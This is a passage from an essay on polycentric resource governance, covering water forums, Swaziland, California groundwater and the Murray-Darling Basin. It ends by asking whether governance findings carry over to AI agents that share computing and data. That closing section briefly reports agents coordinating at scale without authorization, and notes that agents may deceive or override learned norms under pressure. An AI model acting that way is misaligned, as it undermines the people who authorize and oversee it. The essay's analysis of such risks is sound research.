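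*Framing power* is the ability to determine what others see as the problem. Technical experts in Brazil's water agencies control information such as climate forecasts, so they strongly influence what the committees consider urgent. In the dry northeast, they have put the health of rivers first, while in the wetter southeast, hydropower companies dominate decisions at the expense of other water users.

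Participants can also use power to help weaker groups. In Brazil, experts have used climate forecasts to curb the influence of politicians and businesses on the committees. In Indonesia, local charities have used REDD+ to seek more secure land rights for Indigenous groups.

### How a small advantage grows

Suppose a large farm company and 100 households pump from the same aquifer. The water is worth $50,000 a year to the company and $600 to each household, so the households together have more at stake. Any user without a representative when the rules are made will lose half the water's value to them. Sending a representative to a forum costs $1,000 a year.

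If one forum decides everything, the company pays $1,000 for a delegate to protect $25,000. No household would pay that much to protect $300, but four households could share a delegate for $250 each, which is less than each has at stake.

If the same decisions are divided equally among ten forums, the company pays $1,000 to protect $2,500 in each one, so it attends all ten. Each household has only $30 at stake in each forum, so at least 34 of them must split the cost of a delegate to come out ahead. The delegate also protects households that contribute nothing, so each would rather let the others pay. The households have as much to lose in total as before, but organizing is now much harder for them.

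By attending, the company also learns which forum favors it most and can take its disputes there. When the members decide to create an eleventh forum, the company is there to help write the rules on who votes and what membership costs. Research cited by Baldwin and colleagues suggests that taking part may also require fewer resources with experience, which favors those who had the resources to start early.

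Years later, the households may be invited to an advisory committee that meets on a weekday morning. The regime now formally includes them, but hardly any of them attend.

### A land project in Swaziland

In 1996 the government of Swaziland (now Eswatini) asked Japan to help it restore eroded land. *Challenges to polycentric governance of an international development project tackling land degradation* (Orchard and Stringer, 2016) examines the resulting project in one chiefdom of about 84 homesteads. The project involved Japan's aid agency, the agriculture ministry, a Swazi charity and a village committee, and ran from December 2000 until the funders left in January 2004. Researchers surveyed every household in 2002 and again in 2014, ten years after the funding ended.

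The project's planners treated the chiefdom as one community with the same problem. At the planning workshops, households with cattle described gullies on the shared pasture, and the planners designed the project around the gullies. Households without cattle, about a third of the total, worried more about poor soil in their fields. They still had to pay the same membership fee and send someone to work twice a week or face a fine. In return, they kept the right to use the pasture if they ever acquired cattle. In 2002, 89 percent of people were happy to work on the project, but 70 percent felt excluded from its design.

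The villagers had elected the committee, but it answered to the aid agency and the charity. The traditional authorities resented that it made decisions without consulting them. When the funders left, the *Indvuna*, a local official appointed by the chief, chose a new committee that reported to him. To use the land they had worked on, residents then had to pay both the *Indvuna*, for a permit, and the committee. The grazing and cattle-feeding schemes collapsed, partly for lack of money, and residents said the gullies had grown worse. Villagers had also foreseen that the project's drainage channels would overflow but had no way to tell the designers.

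Orchard and Stringer recommend more polycentric governance and blame the top-down design and the existing hierarchy for obstructing it. Their reading is reasonable, because a committee that one official can replace has no real autonomy. But if we explain every such failure as obstruction, these cases can never be evidence against polycentric governance. For a time, the chiefdom did have two bodies with overlapping authority, but they had no shared rules to settle their dispute, and the one that controlled the land won. A new committee in a similar place will probably lose in the same way unless a court or ministry protects it.

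The study covers one chiefdom in Swaziland, an absolute monarchy, so it can't show how common this outcome is. Residents also knew of a similar project in the next village that had done better, which they attributed to its committed leaders.

### Who sits on California's groundwater agencies

California offers a test on a larger scale, in a rich democracy with strong courts. Under a 2014 state law, cities, counties, water districts and other local public bodies formed new agencies, alone or together, to manage groundwater. The law requires the agencies to consider the interests of disadvantaged communities but doesn't specify how. These are communities where the median household income is below 80 percent of the state's.

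According to *Sustainable Groundwater Management in California*, the introduction to a collection of studies, research from 2019 found that only 16 percent of disadvantaged communities had voting seats or other formal representation. Only 28 percent of the agencies with such communities within their boundaries gave any of them formal representation.

Dobbin looked for the reasons in her dissertation, *California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act and the Human Right to Water* (2021), which covers 241 disadvantaged communities with fewer than 10,000 people each, in 109 agencies. More than half of these communities had no public body of their own that could legally form an agency, so they needed a willing partner to get a seat. Some agencies also charged for voting seats, and small water suppliers often lacked the staff to attend meetings.

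Agencies formed jointly by several bodies were more likely to include small disadvantaged communities than agencies formed by a single body. This supports polycentric governance, but the poorest and smallest communities, and those without a city government or public water district, lagged further behind the others under joint agencies. Suppose that 6 percent of the better-off communities and 3 percent of the poorest have seats under single-body agencies, and that the figures are 40 and 12 percent under joint agencies. Both groups gain, but the gap between them widens from 3 percentage points to 28.

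Formal seats seem to matter, though they aren't the only way to be heard, and some communities without one deal with their agency more often than those that have one. In a chapter that Dobbin, Kuo and colleagues (2022) later published as *Drivers of (In)Equity in Collaborative Environmental Governance*, representation was by far the strongest of the influences tested on how well groundwater plans took account of small and rural drinking-water users. All the influences were limited, however, and most affected the plans' enforceable limits less than their general discussion, so a plan can discuss poor communities at length without protecting their wells.

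Small farmers outside the established water districts, many of them immigrants with shallow wells, were also less likely to take part than farmers with connections to those districts.

### How common are exclusion and capture?

The review by Baldwin and colleagues counted at least seven articles that "highlighted the potential" for exclusion and at least four that found polycentric governance potentially vulnerable to manipulation. These are counts of warnings, some of which are based on observed harm.

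In poorer countries, new bodies posed a greater risk of weakening local communities and traditional authorities when outsiders such as donors had proposed them. Swaziland's project also had outside designers, but the traditional authorities ended up in control. New bodies can therefore either weaken the people who already hold power or come under their control.

At least two other articles discuss the possibility that polycentric governance prevents capture (a public body coming to serve a private interest) by aligning people's interests. They show that capture isn't inevitable, but two articles discussing a possibility are weak evidence that polycentric governance usually prevents it.

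### Would one authority be fairer?

Defenders of polycentric governance reply that central agencies are captured too, and that a lobbyist then has only one office to win over. Morrison and colleagues, despite their criticism, wrote in 2017 that polycentric governance is "as vulnerable" to unequal power as other forms. They based that judgment on reading many cases, not on a measured comparison. Even if they are right, neither side gains an advantage.

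Whether several offices are harder to capture than one depends on how they share decisions. Suppose a company wants a pumping permit that it shouldn't get, and has a 30 percent chance of winning over any given office. If one ministry decides, the company's chance of success is 30 percent. If three independent authorities must all approve the permit, the chance falls to 3 percent. If any one of the three can issue it, the chance rises to 66 percent. Indonesia's loggers were in roughly this last position when districts competed to sell timber.

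The rule that protects the aquifer from bad permits can also block good limits. If all three authorities must agree to cut pumping, the company can stop the cut by winning over just one of them, and its chance of doing so is 66 percent. These figures assume that the company's chances with each office are independent. But a company with enough money and friends to win over one office will probably win over the others too, which brings every figure closer to 30 percent.

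Another reply is that several authorities give weak users more places to appeal. There is some evidence for this in California, where advocates for poor communities often turn to state agencies for stricter standards when they feel shut out of local decisions. State law has also recognized a human right to water since 2012. Dobbin also found that the fight over the new agencies helped the environmental justice movement in the San Joaquin Valley grow. A stronger movement could make it easier to send delegates to the next forum, as the 34 households would need to do.

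However, farmers surveyed in California preferred to settle disputes inside the local agency or by local arbitration. People who already do well in a forum have little reason to want an appeal. An appeal also helps only if the higher authority acts on it, and when these studies appeared it was still unclear whether the state was willing to enforce its standards. This reply therefore depends as much on a strong higher authority as on having many local ones. In Swaziland, residents had nobody independent of the chief's hierarchy to turn to.

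### A resilience score after the weakest have left

Suppose 100 households each pump one unit of water from an aquifer every year, and rain puts back 85 units a year. The water table falls, and in a drought 20 households with shallow wells run dry and move away. The other 80 pump less than the rain supplies, so the water table recovers.

A researcher who measures the aquifer will conclude that the regime was resilient, and a survey of the remaining households may support that conclusion. Suppose 10 of the 20 households that left and 60 of the 80 that stayed were satisfied before the drought, so that satisfaction was 70 percent. Among those who remain it is 75 percent, although nobody has become more satisfied. As a share of the original 100 households, it has fallen to 60 percent.

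Researchers expected some wells in California to run dry even if groundwater plans kept water levels above the plans' own minimum thresholds. Small pumpers also left the Los Angeles basins, and quota concentration pushed many boats out of fishing in Nova Scotia.

Resilience requires a regime to keep "essentially the same function," so whether such a regime was resilient depends on which function is meant. It preserved the aquifer but failed to supply a fifth of the people who live above it.

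People also leave for reasons unrelated to governance, and some leave with compensation. A farmer who sells her pumping right and retires is in a different position from one whose well went dry. Researchers can separate these cases by listing the users before the shock, tracing those who left, and recording what they received. Centralized regimes lose weak users too, so a fair comparison needs these records for both kinds of regime.

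## Central intervention in a crisis: the Murray-Darling Basin and California

Premise 6 is that the advantage of polycentric regimes holds in a crisis. Two long droughts are good tests of it, because both led governments to move authority to a higher level. In Australia's Murray-Darling Basin, the federal government took over limiting water use, a job several states had shared. In California, the legislature gave a state board the power to take over groundwater basins that local agencies manage badly. Skeptics can cite both cases as proof that many authorities can't cope when water runs short. Supporters can reply that, under Ostrom's eighth principle, larger authorities are supposed to back up smaller ones.

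### An agreement that needed everyone's consent

The Murray and Darling rivers drain more than a million square kilometers across four states and the Australian Capital Territory. The Wentworth Group's *Blueprint for the next Murray Darling Basin plan* (2026), written by environmental scientists, reports that the basin accounts for 40 percent of Australia's irrigated farm production and supplies household water to more than 2.4 million people.

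Water is mainly a state matter in Australia. In 1914 New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and the federal government agreed to share the Murray. The two upstream states split the flow of the upper river equally and guaranteed South Australia a minimum volume. Agreements in 1987 and 1992 covered the whole basin, created a council of ministers and brought in Queensland.

This regime passes the five tests for polycentric governance more clearly than most cases in the literature. Several governments made and enforced rules about the same rivers, none could overrule the others, and a common agreement bound them all. Its record is therefore evidence about polycentric governance, whether that record is good or bad.

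In 1995 the ministers capped the amount of water that users could take from the rivers, and water use largely stopped growing. But they based the cap on what users were already taking, without assessing how much the rivers could sustain. It didn't cover groundwater, so an irrigator who reached the limit could sometimes drill a well. Every minister had a veto, and nobody could punish a state that exceeded its share. In 2003 the ministers agreed to return 500 gigaliters a year to sites along the Murray (a gigaliter is a billion liters, or about 811 acre-feet). The 2012 federal plan called for more than five times as much.

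### The Millennium Drought and the Water Act

The Millennium Drought lasted from about 1997 to 2009. In 2006–07 less water flowed into the Murray than in any other year on record. Dredges had been keeping the river's mouth open since 2002, and the lakes just upstream later fell below sea level.

The old regime made irrigated farming fairly resilient, but the rivers fared worse, and wetlands bore much of the shortage. Irrigators used about 70 percent less water in 2007–08 than in 2000–01, but the value of what they grew fell by much less. Some crop prices had risen, and farmers could buy and sell water, even across state borders, under rules the states had agreed on. Rice growers, for example, could sell their water to fruit growers who needed it to keep their trees alive.

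In January 2007 Prime Minister John Howard offered A$10 billion for water reform and asked the states to hand over their powers over water. Victoria refused, but Parliament passed the Water Act 2007, relying on powers the federal government already had, such as the power to carry out environmental treaties. The Act created the Murray–Darling Basin Authority, a federal agency, and required it to write a plan to return water use to an environmentally sustainable level. In 2008 the states agreed to transfer limited powers to the federal government.

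In 2010, the Authority published its first estimate that the environment needed water use to fall by 3,000 to 7,600 gigaliters a year. Farmers protested, and some burned copies of the document. The Basin Plan of 2012 set the reduction at 2,750 gigaliters, which lowered the limit on water taken from rivers by a fifth, from about 13,600 gigaliters a year to 10,873. The Plan also aimed to recover another 450 gigaliters if this did no social or economic harm. The limits became binding only in July 2019, twelve years after the Act.

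The states won concessions. The government reduced the target for the northern rivers by 70 gigaliters in 2018. It also agreed to count engineering projects as 605 gigaliters of recovered water, on the theory that a wetland with better gates and channels needs less water. Together these changes reduced the main target to 2,075 gigaliters.

### Buying the water back

To meet the target, the federal government bought water rights from willing sellers and paid for more efficient irrigation systems. A federal official, the Commonwealth Environmental Water Holder, now uses the recovered water for rivers and wetlands.

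Government purchases of water from willing sellers also affect people who don't sell. Suppose 100 farms share a canal that costs A$1 million a year to run, or A$10,000 each. If 30 of them sell their water, the other 70 must pay about A$14,300 each. The packing shed and the local mechanic also lose customers, and nobody compensates them. Parliament capped buybacks at 1,500 gigaliters in 2015, then removed the cap in 2023 and gave governments more time to finish.

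Farm groups have opposed further purchases. In FreshPlaza's *Australian farmers oppose further water buybacks*, the president of the National Farmers' Federation says communities "are still hurting from years of successive buybacks." He has an interest in the outcome, and drought, machinery and falling rural populations have also reduced employment in these towns. But the Authority's own research on the northern basin found losses in some small irrigation towns, and this research led to the 2018 reduction.

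### Limits without meters

The Plan depended on the states to measure how much water people took. In July 2017 the television program *Four Corners* reported allegations that cotton growers on the Barwon-Darling, in northern New South Wales, had taken water illegally and that the state had dropped major investigations. An inquiry led by Ken Matthews, a former head of the National Water Commission, found the state's enforcement ineffective. The Authority's own review found that much of the water taken in the northern basin was unmetered.

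Small errors in reported water use matter at this scale. If a quarter of the 10,873 gigaliters went unmeasured, and users took a fifth more of that water than they declared, they would take about 540 extra gigaliters a year while every official total stayed within the limit.

New South Wales set up a separate water regulator in 2018. In 2021 the federal government moved enforcement from the Authority to a new Inspector-General of Water Compliance, so the agency that wrote the Plan no longer judged whether people followed it. South Australia, the state at the end of the river, had already held a royal commission. Its main finding, reported in SBS's *Royal commission finds Murray-Darling Basin Authority 'acted unlawfully'* in 2019, was that the Authority had broken the law by "completely ignoring" climate projections when it set the limits. The commission also wanted the same penalties for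 illegal pumping in every state.

New South Wales failed to police its irrigators, and the federal agency took years to notice. In Ostrom's terms, the monitors weren't accountable to downstream users or to anyone else who would have lost out if they stayed silent.

### What the Plan has delivered

By 2025 governments had recovered 2,069 gigaliters under the Plan, almost exactly the reduced target. Including earlier recoveries, about 28 percent of the water that farms, towns and industry used to take now goes to the environment, according to the University of Melbourne's *The Murray–Darling Basin Plan Evaluation is out* (2025). Irrigators quote higher totals, such as the figure of more than 2,700 gigaliters in the Narrandera Argus' *Basin Plan Review must secure Australia's food and fibre future* (2026), but these totals may not count the same water.

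The Authority's 2025 evaluation found that ecological decline had stopped at many sites but ecosystems across the basin had not recovered. The federal environment department's *Independent reports confirm Basin Plan on the right track* stresses the gains, including more breeding by native fish and waterbirds, and four million tons of salt flushed from the Murray. Rain probably explains some of these gains, since the very wet years from 2020 to 2022 would have helped fish and birds under any regime.

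The results were less encouraging from 2017 to 2019, the driest three years on record in the basin. The limits took effect only near the end of that period. The lower Darling stopped flowing, and in the summer of 2018–19 fish died in huge numbers at Menindee. Walgett and Wilcannia lost their river supply and relied on bores, and Broken Hill got a new pipeline from the Murray. Scientists disagreed about how much drought and upstream pumping were each to blame.

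Recovering more water may help less than it once did. According to the Authority's own analysis, which Victorian farmers cite and FreshPlaza's *VFF calls to halt water buybacks over limited gains* summarizes, recovering the remaining 550 gigaliters or so would slightly improve only 13 of 115 environmental indicators. That supports spending money on fish passages and on moving water over floodplains. It doesn't show whether the present limits suit a hotter climate, and the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* recommends considering whether they should change for that reason.

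The Plan is now under its first full review, which the Authority must deliver by the end of 2026. A separate review of the Water Act published its interim report on November 5, and the final report is due in February (New England Times, *Basin review names urgent reforms*, 2026). In *Water Act review* (2026), written for an environmental law group, Bulling welcomes the review's proposal to state the priority of environmental sustainability more clearly, but objects that the review doesn't properly address the royal commission's findings.

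### California before 2014

California had no comparable agreement. A landowner could drill a well and pump without telling the state how much. A 1992 law let local agencies write groundwater plans but didn't require them to, and the plans seldom limited pumping. Users could also ask a court to divide the water, as Pasadena had in the Raymond Basin, but someone had to be willing to sue hundreds or thousands of neighbors.

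Under voluntary plans, a district that cut back alone faced the same problem as Pasadena before its lawsuit, because its neighbors could keep pumping. So in most farming areas, no one cut back first. When drought cut river deliveries between 2012 and 2016, growers drilled deeper and pumped more. Well over a thousand household wells failed in Tulare County alone.

The legislature passed the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act in September 2014, in the drought's third year. The Act largely exempts basins that courts had already divided. In the other important basins, it works in steps:

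1. New local agencies write plans to stop harms such as falling water tables and sinking land, within 20 years.
2. The state's Department of Water Resources reviews each plan, normally within two years.
3. If the department finds a plan inadequate, it refers the basin to the State Water Resources Control Board.
4. The board can put the basin on probation after a public hearing. Most pumpers must then report what they take and pay fees to the state.
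5. If the agencies still don't fix the plan, the board can write an interim plan and manage the basin itself until they do.

This is limited intervention power, and it resembles the Raymond Basin lawsuit in changing what happens if local talks fail.

### Probation and the courts

By May 2026 the department had referred seven basins. The State Water Board (2026) listed two, Tulare Lake and Tule in the San Joaquin Valley, as on probation and a third, Pleasant Valley, as under consideration. The other four, Chowchilla, Kaweah, Kern County and Delta-Mendota, had returned to the department's ordinary oversight.

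It took the threat of state intervention to make the 23 local agencies in the Delta-Mendota subbasin coordinate. Their plans had contradicted one another in important ways. According to the State Water Board's *Delta-Mendota Subbasin exits state intervention, returns to DWR oversight*, the Department of Water Resources referred the basin to the board in 2023, the agencies aligned their plans in 2024, and the board dropped the prospect of probation in April 2026.

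Tulare Lake became the first basin on probation on April 16, 2024, and Tule followed that September. The fees, which pay for the state's oversight, are $20 per acre-foot pumped and $300 per well, too little to stop much pumping by themselves. Suppose a farm pumps 1,000 acre-feet from four wells and clears $200 on each acre-foot. Probation would cost it $21,200 a year, while a local plan that cut its pumping by a fifth would cost it $40,000. The owner would rather stay on probation indefinitely, unless she expected the board to take the last step and limit her pumping directly. The cut would be cheaper than the fees only if she cleared less than $106 per acre-foot.

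Some growers may now be in that position. The president of the Kings County Farm Bureau told the Los Angeles Times that no crop in the area was making money. The bureau sued in May 2024, and that September a court stopped the State Water Board from acting on the probation. An appeals court reversed this order in October 2025. On August 12, 2026, the trial court issued a narrower order that blocks enforcement only in the territories of two local agencies, Tri-County Water Authority and Southwest Kings, according to the board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Updates* (2026).

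Those two had asked for exemptions as "good actors," agencies that comply with the law even though their basin as a whole doesn't. The board refused them, and in April 2026 it also refused eight agencies in the Tule basin, though pumpers in two other Tule agencies already had exemptions if they followed local rules. Refusing every exemption can be unfair to a careful agency, but granting them generously would let each agency claim credit for its own plan while the shared aquifer kept falling. Lopez (2026), in *Kings County Farm Bureau lawsuit awaits court ruling*, reports that the judge heard the main arguments on October 6 and 7 and did not say when he would rule. On October 30 the board told pumpers in both basins to file their next reports by February 1, 2027.

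Another ruling concerned environmental groups that had argued that the local plan for the Vina basin, in the north of the state, would not achieve sustainable use. The Legal 500's *California Court Of Appeal Defers SGMA Sustainability Challenges To DWR Review* (2026) reports that the court accepted that outside groups may challenge a plan but upheld the dismissal of their case, after the department had approved the plan. People who think a plan is too weak will therefore depend mainly on the department.

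### What the wells show

The first compulsory pumping reports from the two basins on probation were due on May 1, 2026, more than eleven years after the Act. The Los Angeles Times' *For the first time, California growers have to say how much groundwater* (2026) cites state estimates that these basins lost about 213,000 acre-feet in 2025. Since 2015, parts of the land above them have sunk more than six or seven feet. The sinking damaged the Friant-Kern Canal, which needed $326 million in repairs.

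Statewide results depend heavily on the starting date. The California Department of Water Resources' *California's Groundwater Semi-Annual Update* (2026) compares wells in fall 2025 with earlier years.

| Compared with | Wells that rose | Wells that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2024 | 13% | 15% |
| Fall 2015 | 48% | 14% |
| 20-year trend from 2005 | about 10% | 45% |

The first two rows count changes of about five feet or more, and the last counts wells with a rising or falling trend. Some of the recovery in the ten-year row was likely even without the 2014 Act, because the row starts in 2015, the fourth year of a severe drought. The 20-year row includes a decade before the Act, so it can't show that the Act failed.

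Groundwater storage is a better guide. The Central Valley has lost about 8.1 million acre-feet since 2019, half of it in the Tulare region, and wet years have replaced only part of the water lost in dry years. Local agencies refill aquifers by flooding fields or basins, but mostly when it rains. They put back 4.6 million acre-feet in the wet year of 2023 and 1.1 million in 2025, when reported pumping reached 12.8 million. Rain and rivers also refill aquifers, so pumping can exceed what the agencies put back without causing a loss, but the agencies still reported a combined loss of about 1.5 million acre-feet in 2025. The department's summary is "progress in management with limited improvement in underlying conditions."

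### Three readings

The reading that polycentric governance failed is fair for the old Murray-Darling agreement. Its independent governments had common rules and decades of practice, but their ministers still could not agree to take much less water, even while the river's mouth was closing. The agreement did help farms adapt during the crisis, but it protected water users better than the river.

The charge fits California less well. Before 2014, most of its farming basins had no shared limits on pumping, so they were closer to Hardin's open pasture than to polycentric governance. Their overdraft is evidence against relying on voluntary plans. Los Angeles pumpers had accepted limits decades earlier under the same state law, though they had courts to enforce the limits and imported water to fall back on.

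A second reading is that polycentric governance worked, because a higher level stepped in when lower ones failed. But this can be said of any rescue. If a regime succeeds both when its members cope and when somebody replaces their decisions, no drought could count against it. A fairer test is whether the power to step in already existed. In 2007 it didn't and had to be created. Howard had to ask for new powers, and Parliament had to get around a state that refused.

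California after 2014 passes this test. The law set the conditions for probation from the start, the state applied them, courts limited how it did so, and four of seven basins returned to local management. This is the best evidence in either case for the second reading. But it is limited because those four basins returned by writing better plans, and nobody yet knows whether their water tables will hold. A plan can also satisfy the state while leaving out small communities, few of which have a vote on the agencies.

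The third reading is that the center acted late and that its own plans also fell short. The dates support this.

| | Murray-Darling Basin | California |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the drought | About 1997 | 2012 |
| New law | 2007 | 2014 |
| Binding limits or first probation | Limits in 2019 | Probation in 2024 |
| Higher authority's own failures | Ignored climate projections, missed poor metering | Allowed until 2040, has written no interim plan |
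| Resource by 2025 | Decline stopped at many sites, little wider recovery | Storage still falling in the Central Valley |

State and local resistance may explain much of this delay, but central decisions contributed too. Victoria held out in 2007, states bargained over the target, and a farm group's lawsuit froze probation at Tulare Lake for a year. California's legislature chose the twenty-year deadline there, and according to the royal commission, the federal Authority in the Murray-Darling set its limits without regard to the future climate. A single agency would have faced the same farmers as voters. It might still have acted sooner, but these cases can't show whether it would have, because neither basin ever had one.

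The third reading fits the measured results best and is compatible with parts of the other two. It supports only a weaker form of premise 6. Systems with many authorities got through the worst years with real losses, and did better afterward where a higher authority had a power and was prepared to use it. The sources don't support the stronger claim that many authorities handle a crisis better than one.

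Both reforms also kept the lower levels in place. In California, according to the board's own guidance, probation leaves the local agencies' powers unchanged and the state's role is temporary. In Australia, the old interstate agreement survives as a schedule to the Water Act, and the states still issue water rights and do most of the policing. The number of authorities on the Murray has gone up since the federal government stepped in. The terms of reference for the Productivity Commission (2023), the government's economic adviser, list six federal bodies, in addition to the states, with duties under the Plan. South Australia added a Commissioner for the River Murray in late 2025 to press for the final 450 gigaliters, and the interim report on the Water Act proposes new water institutions led by First Nations.

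## Whether the findings carry over to AI agents

AI agents compete for scarce resources, as pumpers and fishers do. Premise 7 is that the finding about polycentric regimes carries over to AI agents. None of the resource cases had software among its users, so the premise holds only if agents and the resources they share resemble farmers and canals in the ways that mattered to the finding.

### What agents share

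Computing capacity is the closest match to a canal, because a processor working for one agent can't work for another at the same time. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which many AI assistants, each working for a different person, use an online interface that can handle only a limited number of requests. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model that most current agents run on.) If too many assistants send requests as fast as they can, the interface slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous, can't negotiate, and act too quickly for people to approve each request.

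Data are different, since copying a file leaves the original intact. But a server can deliver only a limited number of copies at once. Willis and colleagues note that programs gathering training data for language models have knocked small code-hosting sites offline. Agents also share message channels, which can clog, and stores of notes, which can fill with errors. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a shared store of notes as a commons that needs rules on who may add to it and how to settle disagreements.

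Some of the resources AI agents share aren't common-pool resources, because it is easy to keep users out. A company that runs an API can refuse anyone without a key and charge for each request. A public website is more like an aquifer, because it is harder to keep users out. Most APIs also recover soon after a surge in requests ends, whereas West Basin still had seawater trapped in it decades later. Quick recovery makes mistakes less harmful and lets people try out different rules, but it also removes the threat of lasting loss that pushed many pumpers to negotiate.

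### Who can make the rules

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, sorts agent systems by how much common governance they have. In a singular setting, one organization governs every agent. In a federated setting, several organizations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, but none can control the others' agents. In an open setting, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

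A singular setting is a centralized regime because the company can rewrite or switch off every agent, even if it appoints some as lawmakers and others as judges. A federated setting can be polycentric if the organizations keep their autonomy in practice. Reid and colleagues write that governance in open settings, where it exists, emerges polycentrically. But without shared overarching rules, many of these settings would count as fragmented rather than polycentric.

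*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined an open setting built around OpenClaw, free software for running agents, and Moltbook, a social network where more than 770,000 agents had registered. Ruan checked public documents for 64 functions derived from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every society needs. He found evidence of at most 19 percent of these functions, and no coordination between the parts. Ruan concedes that the theory's assumption that social systems tend toward integration may not hold for agents that compete or deceive. Still, the low score fits other signs of weak governance, including 1,184 malicious add-ons and a leak of 1.5 million access tokens.

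The choice between one authority and several is most practical in federated settings, because in a singular setting the owner already has control, and in an open one nobody has enough power to be the single authority.

### What researchers have proposed and tested

Several recent papers apply Ostrom's ideas to AI. Garrido-Merchán uses her eight principles to classify arrangements for sharing data, computing capacity, models, knowledge and energy, such as data cooperatives and public computing programs. People run these institutions, so we learn little from this work about agents that govern themselves. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, builds the principles into a mathematical model of firms that employ both people and AI agents. In the model, the principles change the payoffs to make cooperation more attractive. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes governing agents with external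 rules, on the grounds that an agent under pressure may override a norm it learned in training.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) presents the most detailed design, a system based on the separation of powers. Agents propose and vote on rules, which become smart contracts (programs on a public blockchain that run exactly as written). Other software carries out the work within those rules. A panel of people judges disputes, and every agent has a human owner who puts down a deposit that the panel can take. Penalties rise from a warning to loss of the deposit to a freeze on the agent, in line with Ostrom's fifth principle.

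The agents control less than the pumpers of West Basin did. They decide how to divide up work and budgets, but people set the procedures and the standards for judging the agents. This arrangement is closer to co-management than to polycentric governance. Ruan and Zhang estimate that with the default settings, the system would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so officials would have to keep adjusting it.

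Unlike studies of river basins, their planned experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four regimes and subject each one to the same shock at round 100, when 15 hostile agents would join and 20 trusted ones would leave. But the experiments are still in progress, and the paper reports no results. The table separates designs like this one from studies that have tested agents.

| Work | What it offers | Evidence from agents |
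|---|---|---|
| Garrido-Merchán | A classification of ways to share AI resources | None |
| Harré | A mathematical model based on Ostrom's principles | None |
| *Institutional AI* | Outside rules for agents | None, as a governance framework |
| *Governed Collaborative Memory* | Rules for shared memory | Records from one running system, offered as a "design hypothesis" |
| Ruan and Zhang | Separation of powers | Experiments in progress |
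| Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | Agents that write and vote on laws for a fishery | Repeated runs with eight models |
| Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma* | Agents that choose leaders and can leave them | Ten simulations with 30 agents each |

### The five conditions from West Basin

Blomquist and Ostrom's 1985 article on West Basin began with a model by the economists Lewis and Cowens, in which fishers conserve a stock forever without any institutions. The model requires that all fishers be identical, know everything about the stock, communicate effortlessly, see the total catch without error, and respond to a single case of overfishing by overfishing forever. No real group meets these conditions, so Blomquist and Ostrom asked which institutions could bring people close enough to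 them. AI agents come closer than people do in some respects, because copies of one program are identical and can exchange messages with almost no effort.

**Information.** West Basin's pumpers learned the state of their aquifer from a state agency and from the court's investigation. A company that runs an interface knows the interface's capacity and who is using it, but the agents know only what the company publishes. In an open setting, perhaps nobody has the full figures.

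**Communication.** The pumpers created an association where they could discuss the problem before committing to anything. Agents can talk far more easily, but talking may help them less. The volunteers in Ostrom's experiments often kept agreements that nobody could enforce. According to Ruan and Zhang, when Dante repeated those experiments with language models in 2025, the agents reached full efficiency with agreements backed by penalties but failed when they could only talk. Coordination is also not enough for governance, since agents in a 2026 evaluation coordinated at scale without authorization.

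**Symmetry.** Pumpers had unequal stakes, so they shared costs in proportion to their pumping or their rights. Stakes can be unequal even among identical agents, because one owner may run ten of them and another ten thousand. Many experiments assume equality. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs every agent in a team on the same model to keep their abilities equal. By contrast, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool.

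**Enforcement.** West Basin's first agreement took effect only after enough pumpers had signed, and any signer could then sue a violator. Software can enforce limits better where someone controls access, because an interface can refuse requests over the limit. But a company that can refuse every request has more power over the agents than California's water board has over local agencies.

**Monitoring.** A state agency served as West Basin's watermaster, and the state paid a third of the cost. For AI agents, logs make it cheap to count what each account uses, but they don't necessarily show who owns each account or whether one owner has fifty of them.

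### Copies, exit and a stake in the future

Pumpers and farmers also had things in common simply because they were people who lived in one place. For example, they could not copy themselves. If each registered agent may send 100 requests a minute, an owner who makes nine copies of an agent can send 1,000. Copying also gives an owner extra votes under a rule of one vote per agent, which Ruan and Zhang use, although their required deposit makes copying more expensive. Even without cheating, the number of registered agents means little. Ruan cites research that found only about 12 percent of Moltbook's registered agents active in the period studied. West Basin's association avoided the problem by tying votes to declared pumping. A federated system could tie limits and votes to owners, but it would need a reliable way to link agents to them, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity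 among the gaps.

Pumpers also expected to need the aquifer next year. The eight farmers who share an aquifer earn an extra $40.50 a day each if they all pump for four and a half hours, and $16 if they all overpump. Suppose they agree to overpump forever once anyone cheats, as Lewis and Cowens's fishers would. A farmer who pumps for all ten hours of her working day gains $76.25 that day and $16 on each later day. If p is the chance that there will be another day, she does at least as well by keeping the agreement when

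40.5 / (1 − p) ≥ 76.25 + 16p / (1 − p)

which is true when p is at least about 0.59. A farmer with land above the aquifer easily meets that condition. An agent that someone starts for one task and then shuts down has a p close to zero, so the threat has no effect on it. Its owner may use the interface for years, however, and can instruct the agent accordingly.

Sanctions raise the same issue. A fine costs a pumper money, and a public report like Central Basin's can embarrass them. An agent doesn't live on its own income or reputation, so AgentCity sends penalties to its human owner. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that an owner who is willing to lose the deposit can keep breaking the rules until caught. A court must also be able to reach the owner.

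Leaving was expensive for pumpers, who would have had to sell their property or buy water elsewhere. An agent's owner can often close one account and open another, so a ban may achieve little. But being able to leave easily can also protect agents from a bad authority. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues model groups that share a fixed running cost and let a leader decide for them. Each member pays less in a bigger group, but the leader has less to lose when one member leaves.

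Suppose a group costs 60 a round to run, however many members it has, and its leader can gain 1 by exploiting a member for a round. Half the time, the member notices and leaves for good. After each round there is an 80 percent chance that the game continues, which makes a lasting loss count as much as four rounds of it. When one of m members leaves, the leader's own share of the cost rises from 60/m to 60/(m − 1), an increase of 60/(m(m − 1)). The leader's expected loss is therefore

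0.5 × 4 × 60 / (m(m − 1)) = 120 / (m(m − 1))

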